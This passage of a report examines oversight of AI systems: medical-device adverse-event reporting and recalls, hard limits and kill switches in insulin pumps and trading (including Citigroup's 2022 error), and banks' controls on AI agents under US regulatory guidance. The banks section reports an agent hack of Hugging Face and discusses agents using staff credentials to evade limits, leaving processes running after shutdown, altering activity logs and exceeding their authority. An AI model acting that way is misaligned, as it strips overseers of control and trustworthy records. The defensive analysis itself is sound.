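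The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and publishes them in its MAUDE database. In March 2026 it launched a combined system meant to cover all the products it regulates, and it planned to add devices by the end of May. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the new system should make reports easier to search and compare, but it doesn't change who has to file them.

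For cars, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* covers crashes in which an automated system was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before, since a system might hand control back to the driver just before impact. The order covers both driverless systems and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Companies must report within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. According to an earlier Federal Register notice, the order binds only the companies NHTSA has served with it. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have sometimes confused the two kinds of system, so the reports need checking.

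Most of what financial firms report to their supervisors isn't about AI. In 2021, US banking regulators adopted a rule that gave banks 36 hours to report a serious computer-security incident, such as a failure that stops customers from reaching their accounts. The rule probably wouldn't cover a credit model that wrongly refused good borrowers for a year, because that doesn't interrupt any service. The Basel backtest checks a model's accuracy, not whether anyone exceeded a limit, so it doesn't fill this gap. The public knows how often JPMorgan breached its limits in 2012 because a Senate subcommittee investigated.

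### Breaches that no duty covers

If a hospital runs the TriVerity infection test outside its intended use and gets a correct result, neither the hospital nor the manufacturer has anything to report, because nobody was hurt and the test didn't malfunction. This is true even if the hospital does it 500 times. Similarly, a Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone has not crashed, so the crash-reporting order doesn't apply.

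Many faults in learned models don't show up in any single case. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That estimate could be good, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. The FDA's reporting form is designed for events that happened to a particular person, so it doesn't capture a fault that appears only across a group. For the same reason, the reporting system misses drift and models that work well on average but poorly for one ethnic group.

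Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also tell the FDA each quarter about substantial changes to a model's training data or conditions of use. This would help with changes the manufacturer knows about, but it would not reveal a change in a hospital's patients that nobody had noticed.

Some hospital software isn't a medical device, so the device rules don't apply however badly it performs. This probably includes programs that look for stolen drugs, like the one that missed the thefts at Erlanger, because they don't diagnose or treat patients. Doctors may also stop using a tool that gives poor advice. They then have no reason to file a report, and the manufacturer may never hear of the problem.

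### What the device reports contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Two products account for 594 of the reports (63%): a machine that identifies microbes (319) and a blood-glucose meter with a phone app (275). These products may have had more users, or manufacturers who reported more carefully, so the counts don't show that they are the most dangerous AI devices.

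The event date was missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and none gave the event's location. Some reports were also mislabeled. Two were listed as deaths, both among users of the glucose meter, but according to the text, one death was unrelated to the device, and nothing in the other report suggested that the device was involved. In a report about HeartFlow, which assesses blood flow in the heart from scans, a patient with severe chest pain had earlier received a false negative result. The company blamed an analyst's mistake rather than the software.

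A device with few reports isn't necessarily safe. One system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the intended staff.

Other counts of AI-device reports differ widely, partly because they use different periods and lists of devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 reports about 36 of 691 devices. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, and at least 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some of the other 92% may also involve AI, because a nurse may describe a wrong reading without knowing that a learned model produced it. Not all of the 8% describe AI faults. Reuters found 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart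 monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, but Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one.

The lack of reports about software sold on its own is even harder to interpret. In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, Hardian Health, a regulatory consultancy, lists ten categories with 244 authorised AI products, such as programs that look for cancer or fractures in scans, and says that none has ever had a report or a recall. That claim is doubtful, since Babic and colleagues' data include two reports for one of the ten categories, software that flags urgent scans. Even so, there are remarkably few reports for products that hospitals use widely.

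Hardian Health argues that users and manufacturers aren't reporting errors, noting that a program with 95% accuracy is wrong in 5% of cases. Under-reporting is the most likely explanation for the low number of reports, but the 5% error rate doesn't prove it. A missed cancer may fall within the performance the FDA accepted, so a manufacturer could reasonably decide that the program hadn't malfunctioned.

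### What recalls add

A recall is the correction or removal of a product that breaks the FDA's rules. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls voluntarily, and a recall can be as minor as a software update. Recalls are better evidence of a fault than individual reports because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs fixing.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, in 182 events. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 events. Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) occurred within a year of the device's FDA clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

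The doubling refers to how early the recalls came, not to how likely AI devices were to have one. The 43% is a share of recall events, and one device could have several. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year and 8.2% within five. The early share may be high because many AI devices were new. If the FDA cleared a device in January 2024, any recall in the study had to fall within its first year.

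Devices with no reported clinical validation (testing on patients or their data) had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical trials was one of the most important drivers of recalls, but the study can't confirm that it causes them. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest this might reflect investor pressure to launch quickly. These companies may also sell more devices, which gives users more chances to find a fault, and the analysis did not adjust for how much hospitals used each device.

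*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a similar group of 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those with no information about one in their public documents.

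The researchers then estimated how each characteristic affected the risk of recall, accounting for the others. A hazard ratio of 2 means twice the risk at any given time, and 1 means no difference.

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combines software and hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Manufacturer's safety notice in Europe, no FDA report | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
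| Reported problem with how people used it | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Report with too little information | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| No information on a clinical study | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The last three intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still count these characteristics as raising the risk, because their rule requires only an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information is missing. The uncertainty around each figure is much larger than the differences between them. Lee and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence on clinical studies, though device use is unknown in both.

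Usage problems come closest to a breach of intended use. They appeared in the records of 31 devices, 12 of which had a recall, more than for any other kind of problem. But the category covers any use the manufacturer didn't expect, so it may include a technician pressing the wrong button as well as a hospital scanning the wrong patients. The link with recalls may also be partly circular, because manufacturers publish safety notices to announce corrective action, and a notice may be the European announcement of the same recall.

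The records also don't show how many recalls involved a learned model's output. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues attribute half of AI-device recalls to device design or software design, relying mostly on the manufacturers' own explanations. A fault in the code that displays a scan would count as software design even if the model had read the scan correctly.

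### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

The TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

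Before the change, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100. According to Reuters, the reports describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

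It is tempting to infer that machine learning made the system more dangerous. The longer period after the change explains little of the rise. Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. But the number of reports depends on three things:

Reports = operations × share of operations with a problem × reports per problem

The reports the FDA receives about TruDi don't include the number of operations that used it, so nobody can calculate from them how the risk per operation changed. If three times as many operations used TruDi and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, the number of reports would rise ninefold without any change in the system's safety. Sales often grow after a product launch, and news of a lawsuit can prompt hospitals to report events they would otherwise not have reported. The FDA also sometimes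 receives several reports about one incident.

Even if the risk did rise, machine learning might not be the cause. The function Acclarent described plans a path, while most of the injury reports concern an instrument's position. A navigation system can show the wrong position if staff align the patient's scan badly with the patient's head, which happens before any learned model runs. Other parts of the software, or the mix of surgeons and operations, may also have changed around the same time.

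A ninefold rise in reports is still a good reason to investigate. Investigators would need the system's logs and the number of operations performed with each software version to determine whether the displayed positions were wrong and which component produced them.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. The company has a financial interest in saying so, but it is right about the limits of the reports. The FDA warns in *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* that the reports alone can't show how often an event happens or what caused it.

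The two stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, have sued in Texas over operations in June 2022 and May 2023. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases are not independent tests of the system. Fernihough alleges in her suit that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and ignored a warning from the surgeon, who was also a paid consultant to the company. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but didn't design or make it. Both suits were still under way when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

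Public tallies can include such allegations. The AI Incident Database's *Erin Ralph* lists her operation as an incident, although the entry also records the companies' denial. A count that treats every entry in the database as a confirmed AI failure would therefore include this disputed case.

### ECRI's channel and survey

ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety non-profit, announced in August that its problem-reporting network would accept reports about AI. Hospitals and clinicians can report a wrong output even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. The network covers AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so it can receive cases that fall outside the FDA's rules. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found.

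Reports to ECRI are voluntary and confidential. They could reveal new kinds of failure, especially if several hospitals describe the same one, but they can't measure how common those failures are. A hospital that sends more reports than its neighbour may have worse software, or its staff may be better at noticing and reporting failures.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of whom manage quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The true share could be anywhere from 31% to 66%, depending on how many of the unsure respondents had seen one. Nine percent of respondents, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

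These are shares of people, not of AI outputs, so a manager who saw one bad summary all year counts the same as one who saw 500. The respondents may also not be representative of American hospitals. The 35% is still informative because many of these people would be responsible for reporting an error, and they can't report one if they don't know whether it happened.

### How often breaches occur

These sources don't show how often AI systems breach their limits. Manufacturers had recalled about one in twenty authorised AI medical devices by late 2024, but recalls don't measure breaches. A manufacturer can recall a device that never exceeded its intended use, and a hospital can use a device on the wrong patients for years without prompting a recall. For AI systems in banks and industrial plants, there is no public list comparable to the one for authorised medical devices.

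The share of uses that fall outside a limit is unknown. Calculating it requires a count of all uses and a way to find the breaches among them, including harmless ones. More reports won't provide either, because a breach is reported only if someone notices a problem and decides to report it. Suppose a device has 10 reported breaches. If staff notice half of all breaches and report half of those, the true number is about 40. If they notice one in ten and report one in ten of those, it is about 1,000.

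A hospital could directly estimate how often a device is used outside its intended use by checking a random sample of its records. It might take 3,000 uses and compare each patient and purpose with the approved ones. If 12 were outside the intended use, the rate would be about 4 in 1,000. If none were, the hospital could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000. This works only if the hospital records every use, and many hospitals don't.

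## Limits and shutdowns enforced outside the model

Monitoring and human review often find a problem only after a system has acted. With a hard limit, a separate mechanism checks each action before it happens and blocks any outside a set boundary, so safety doesn't depend on the model being right. A soft warning is weaker because it only alerts a person, who can dismiss it.

The check can be much simpler than the model. A trading model may combine thousands of inputs to decide on an order, but a program that rejects any order above 5,000 shares needs only the order's size, so engineers can test it thoroughly. It works whether someone has altered the model, the market has changed or an agent has misread its instructions, because it checks only the order.

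The check also has to be independent of the system it checks. Suppose a boiler's controller lets the pressure climb too high on one day in 1,000, and the safety device that should shut off the burner fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen on one day in a million. But if the controller and the safety device share a pressure sensor, and it sticks at a low reading on one day in 10,000, the controller keeps adding heat and the safety device does nothing. A double failure is then about 100 times as likely. A safety device therefore needs its own sensor, its own way of cutting the fuel, and settings that the controller can't change.

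### Insulin pumps and data-centre cooling

An automated insulin delivery system estimates a patient's blood sugar with a sensor under the skin, and an algorithm adjusts the pump's dose every few minutes. Too much insulin can make a patient lose consciousness or die, so a cap on the dose is an obvious safeguard.

Suppose the pump can give at most 1 unit every five minutes. The sensor wrongly reads high, the algorithm calculates a dose of 3 units, and the pump gives 1. If this repeats every five minutes, the patient receives 12 units in an hour, though no single dose exceeds the cap. A second cap of 4 units in any hour would have stopped the pump after 20 minutes.

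No single fixed cap on insulin doses suits every patient. Even 4 units could be too much for a patient whose blood sugar is actually normal, while another might need 6 after a large meal. A cap limits the size of an error but can't correct the sensor reading that caused it.

Operators can put similar bounds on a learned model that adjusts a data centre's cooling to save electricity. For example, the building's ordinary control system might accept the model's settings only if they keep the cold air between 18 and 27 °C, and take over if they don't or if the model stops responding. The model can adjust the cooling within that range to save electricity, but it can't widen the range.

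A limit applies only to the variable being measured. If a blocked vent makes one row of servers overheat while the air at the sensor stays at 24 °C, the control system will accept every setting. The operator would also need a sensor near the servers.

### Checks before an order reaches an exchange

Under the US market-access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's system must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders whose price or size suggests a mistake, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't leave them to the customer placing the orders.

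The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires similar limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. It also requires a throttle that counts how many times an algorithm has applied its strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The throttle suits a fault like Knight Capital's, where most of the damage came from repetition.

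Under the EU rules, a firm can still submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it.

These controls work only if they are set correctly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists common failures at US brokers. Some brokers set thresholds too high for their type of business, excluded certain kinds of order from the checks, or raised a limit temporarily without making sure it was lowered again. Others relied on several controls without considering their combined effect. For example, if a customer has five connections to exchanges and each allows 1,000 messages a second, the customer can send 5,000 a second without exceeding any one limit.

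### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge but made a mistake with the order. The software that processed it followed fixed rules, so this was not an AI failure. The case is useful because the order ran into several hard limits and soft warnings, and two UK regulators published detailed accounts of what each limit and warning did.

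According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader could enter the size of the sale as a sum of money or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

One field on the screen should have shown the value of the sale. Its data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader, who meant to sell $58 million. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

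At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 came from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once without scrolling down. One of them concerned the $100 million soft limit on the sale's total value, but because of the missing data it said only that the software couldn't find the total. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

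| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked them at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order, it sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

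The hard limits that worked applied to each company's shares separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares per order. They stopped 58 orders. The other 291 orders totaled $196 billion, but they averaged about $670 million each and none exceeded either limit.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total. The bank's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order. But a $4 billion limit would not by itself have stopped a mistaken sale of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader intended.

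Another control suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, 11 minutes after sending the orders, when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk six minutes before the mistake. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders but did not escalate them. Its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling, although the explanation was in Citigroup's own system. A second monitoring team's system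 filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

The FCA fined Citigroup's London firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in all, each after a 30% discount for settling. Within 11 days of the incident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit on the total, cut the limit per order from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5%. These changes were evidently not hard to make, and the Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. It also faulted Citigroup for testing each system separately, since a test that followed an order through all of them could have exposed the gaps.

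### Kill functions and the five-second pause

A kill switch immediately stops a system or cuts off its access. The EU rules require a trading firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange immediately. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Without that information, a firm with one faulty algorithm might have to stop all its algorithms.

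According to the legal information service Better Regulation, exchanges in the EU must also have a kill function that can cancel a member's orders at the member's request. This gives a firm another way to stop its orders if it loses control of its own computers. At Citigroup, the trader needed several attempts to cancel the mistaken sale.

Neither kind of kill function can undo completed trades. If an algorithm has bought $500 million of shares by mistake, cancelling its remaining orders stops the position from growing, but the firm still has to sell what it bought.

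A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone, usually after a sharp price move. The best-known example is from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within minutes. It was not an AI case. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's automated selling program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Few traders were willing to buy them.

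At 2:45:28, CME, the exchange that ran the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. The pause came from its "stop logic", which guards against a chain reaction of stop-loss orders. These are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The E-mini price then stabilised and began to recover.

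The exchange didn't have to identify the seller or work out what had gone wrong. The selling program kept running until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

In its statement on the official report, CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing buy orders. CME has an interest in praising its own mechanism, but slides from the SEC (2010) also show the rebound starting with the pause. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, though nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before, according to the futures industry association FIA. Another large sale could therefore still have moved the price sharply.

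The pause also covered only the futures. A second liquidity crisis began at about the same time, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. Regulators and exchanges responded with a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. The circuit breakers stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price rose or fell by 10% within five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

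### A kill switch for AI trading

As part of its work on herding, the Bank of England is exploring whether AI trading needs a similar safeguard. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether a mechanism like a circuit breaker or kill switch should limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose a rule.

A circuit breaker that reacts to prices would already respond to a crash caused by AI, because it doesn't depend on the cause. A new mechanism would add most if it acted earlier or stopped only the AI agents. Acting earlier would mean more false alarms. Stopping only the agents would require a reliable way to tell their orders from everyone else's, and it could make matters worse if some of them were buying. If faulty agents were selling $1 billion of shares while other agents were buying $600 million, switching off all the agents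 would also remove those buyers, and human investors still trying to sell might find no buyers.

### Banks' limits on their own agents

In November 2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on AI agents they had built themselves. The banks were reacting to the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. No bank had suffered such an incident, according to the report, which Hindustan Times published as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*.

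Many of the measures are hard limits. Banks are giving agents fewer credentials to restrict which systems they can reach, and are separating agents from critical systems. Banks are also limiting how long an agent can keep working and how much it can do. If an agent can read 200 customer files an hour and work for two hours at a time, a mistake in its instructions can affect at most 400 files before someone has to restart it.

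The banks are also keeping records of agents' activity where the agents can't alter them. Investigators need these records to see which systems an agent used, what it did there and whether a person approved it. An agent that could edit the records could delete or change evidence of a breach, even by accident.

Four sources said that banks were reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started. Identifying these processes is important because they could keep running after the agent has stopped. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials, which could let it get around limits that apply only to its own account.

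All of this comes from unnamed sources, and some of it, including the caps on running time and volume, comes from only one. The report doesn't include the banks' names or details of how strict their limits are. It is evidence that some banks are taking these steps, but it doesn't show how well the steps work.

The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that US bank examiners had begun asking banks whether they had controls such as kill switches for AI. The answers aren't public. A widely quoted figure, 72%, comes from a survey of 230 American bankers by Wolters Kluwer, the company that sells the drug-theft software used at Erlanger. When asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, 34% of the bankers chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* overstates this result, because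 a bank can have a kill switch and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations.

Limits like these matter more if people can't check everything an agent does. Breeden doubts it is realistic to rely on a person for every action. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 agents and each takes 200 steps a day. If a person needs ten seconds to approve each step, the bank would need about 70 people approving steps for eight hours a day. Ten seconds is also rarely enough to understand a step. The bank could instead let agents take small, reversible steps within hard limits and require human approval for the rest, such as payments above $10,000.

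The bank would still have to track the total of small payments. An agent that may pay up to $10,000 without approval could send the same supplier $9,000 50 times in a day, or $450,000. A daily cap of $50,000 for each supplier would block the sixth payment. But if 20 agents can each pay that supplier, the cap has to apply to their combined payments. Otherwise they could send up to $1 million a day.

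### When stopping does harm

Shutting down a system is safe only if the process it controls can do without it. Turning off the burner usually makes a boiler safer. Turning off an insulin pump protects a patient who is getting too much insulin, but a patient with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill after several hours without any. If the pump's algorithm becomes unreliable, it may be better to sound an alarm and switch the pump to a fixed rate that a doctor has set in advance.

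Stopping halfway can also leave a trading firm with more risk than it started with. Suppose an algorithm buys $50 million of shares and is about to sell $50 million of futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If someone presses the kill switch between the two trades, the firm is left with unprotected shares, and a 5% fall would cost it $2.5 million. The EU rules therefore require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, to have another way to manage the positions it leaves behind, and to test these arrangements every year.

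People can also be slow to use a kill switch because the shutdown itself might cause harm. If an agent screens a bank's payments for fraud, switching it off means either letting payments through unchecked or holding them up. An employee who suspects a fault may wait for more evidence while the agent keeps making mistakes. The decision is easier if another process is ready to take over.

One of Reuters' sources said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. These backups need enough capacity as well as the right procedures. If an agent reviews 5,000 suspicious payments a day and each would take a person six minutes, replacing the agent would take 500 hours of work a day, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. A bank with ten trained reviewers could check about 800 payments a day, so it would have to decide in advance which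 ones to check first.

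## What regulators and operators now require before and after deployment

Hard limits and kill switches act on a system already running. Regulators also want organisations to define a system's purpose and test it before deployment, then keep checking it afterwards. Banks, hospitals and infrastructure operators describe these steps differently, but most follow the same cycle.

### The approval cycle

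The organisation first writes down what the system may do and where its authority ends. Independent validators then test whether it works for that purpose, and a committee or senior manager approves it, often with conditions. Once the system is in use, staff monitor it and send it back for a new validation and approval if it performs badly or if someone wants to change it or its use.

Suppose a bank wants a machine-learning model to decide on personal loans of up to $20,000 for people who have been customers for at least a year. Validators test it on 8,000 past loans that the developers didn't use. The model predicts 240 defaults, close to the actual 248, so the bank approves it on condition that staff stop using it and review it if more than 4% of borrowers default. The bank then makes 2,000 loans, and 61 borrowers default, well below the limit of 80.

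A year later, the marketing team wants to offer the same loans to strangers through an app. The model is performing well, but nobody has tested it on strangers, so the proposal has to go back to validation. If the purpose had not been written down, the marketing team could have seen the app as just another way to reach borrowers. The bank would also have had little basis for setting its alarm at 4% without the validation result of about 3%.

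### The 2026 guidance for US banks

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is the main American document on how banks should develop, validate, monitor and retire their models. The Fed issued it on 17 April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced guidance from 2011, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

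The agencies want development to begin with a clear statement of purpose. They warn that even an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, and say that a bank extending a model to a new use should consider further analysis and review its controls. Validators assess the model's design and assumptions and compare its outputs with what later happened.

Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. A bank that uses a model before validation is complete should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, if a recession has made a bank's old model unreliable, the bank might let the new one decide only on loans below $5,000 until the validators finish.

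After launch, the bank should monitor whether changes in products, customers or markets have affected the model's performance. If results move well outside what the bank expected, it should consider adjusting or rebuilding the model. The agencies let the bank decide how often to run these checks.

How much oversight a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines its purpose with how much of the bank's business relies on it. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor it, and watch for conditions that would make it material. A model that scores customers to decide who receives a leaflet might be immaterial, but it would need much closer scrutiny if the bank began using those scores to set credit limits.

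The agencies also ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Two Sigma's ticket procedure would not have qualified, because it recorded changes without anyone judging them. Banks should also check how models depend on each other. If five lending models use the same house-price forecast, an error in it affects all five, even if each passed its own validation.

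The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, although a bank may not get the code or the data behind them. The bank can still compare their predictions with outcomes among its own customers.

### What SR 26-2 leaves out

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most software that only follows fixed rules, so Knight Capital's order router would probably fall outside the guidance even if a bank had owned it.

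The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should instead use their existing risk practices to decide what controls these systems need. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that this leaves bankers to work out the problems of AI agents on their own.

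The agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. They add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

Suppose a bank never validates the model that estimates its loan losses. An examiner can't criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance. If the model leads the bank to set aside $200 million for losses when it needs $500 million, the examiner may have grounds to act, but by then the bank has already taken on the risk. The examiner could argue earlier that leaving such an important model untested is itself unsafe, though the bank could reply that the guidance lets it decide when and how thoroughly to validate.

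The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, said the agencies planned to ask for public comment "in the near future" on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They had apparently not done so seven months later, since the regulatory background in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), written by the law firm Steptoe in mid-November, doesn't mention a request.

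The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' computer systems. The agency asks how examiners can tell unsafe use of new technology from a properly controlled experiment, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The request mentions agentic AI but is narrower than the one the three agencies promised.

### The Comptroller's framework for agents

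On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for the systems that SR 26-2 excludes. The OCC calls these systems "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The name doesn't mean that a system is more intelligent than people. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of such a system and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

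The OCC's framework has 16 components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The first covers an agent's purpose and permitted use. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC suggests that a bank might document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who may start it, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must review or suspend it.

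The OCC also suggests writing these boundaries in terms that someone can test. "Helps customers with their accounts" is too vague to test. The law firm Mayer Brown gives the example of a customer-service agent that may answer questions about accounts and book appointments but may not waive fees or issue refunds. A tester can ask such an agent for a refund 500 times, in different words, and count how often it tries to issue one.

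Under the framework, activity outside the approved purpose "may be treated as a control failure" even if the result looks reasonable. If the customer-service agent waives a $30 fee for someone who deserved it, the bank loses very little, but the agent has still exceeded its authority. Examiners who count such cases could find a weak limit before it leads to a larger loss.

### Four tiers of risk

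The framework includes four illustrative tiers. Tier 4 is for the lowest-risk uses, which people fully control and which expose no sensitive data. Tier 1 is for the most critical, where a system has significant autonomy and could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances. Examiners may consider seven factors:

- the consequences of a decision
- whether anyone can reverse it
- its effect on customers or finances
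- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of its data
- how well people can explain its outputs
- where the system came from

A system's technical sophistication matters less than what it can do. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. This approach includes some fixed-rule software that SR 26-2 leaves out.

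A system can also become riskier without any change to its model. Suppose a bank's agent drafts replies to complaints and an employee approves each one. The bank then lets the agent send replies itself and issue refunds of up to $100. A check of the model's files would find no difference, but a mistake can now reach customers and cost money before anyone has seen it. Changes in permissions therefore need to trigger re-approval as well.

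Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't mandate a scoring formula or assign a fixed set of controls to each tier. Two examiners could therefore put the same agent in different tiers, or agree on the tier and expect different controls.

### Testing and overseeing an agent

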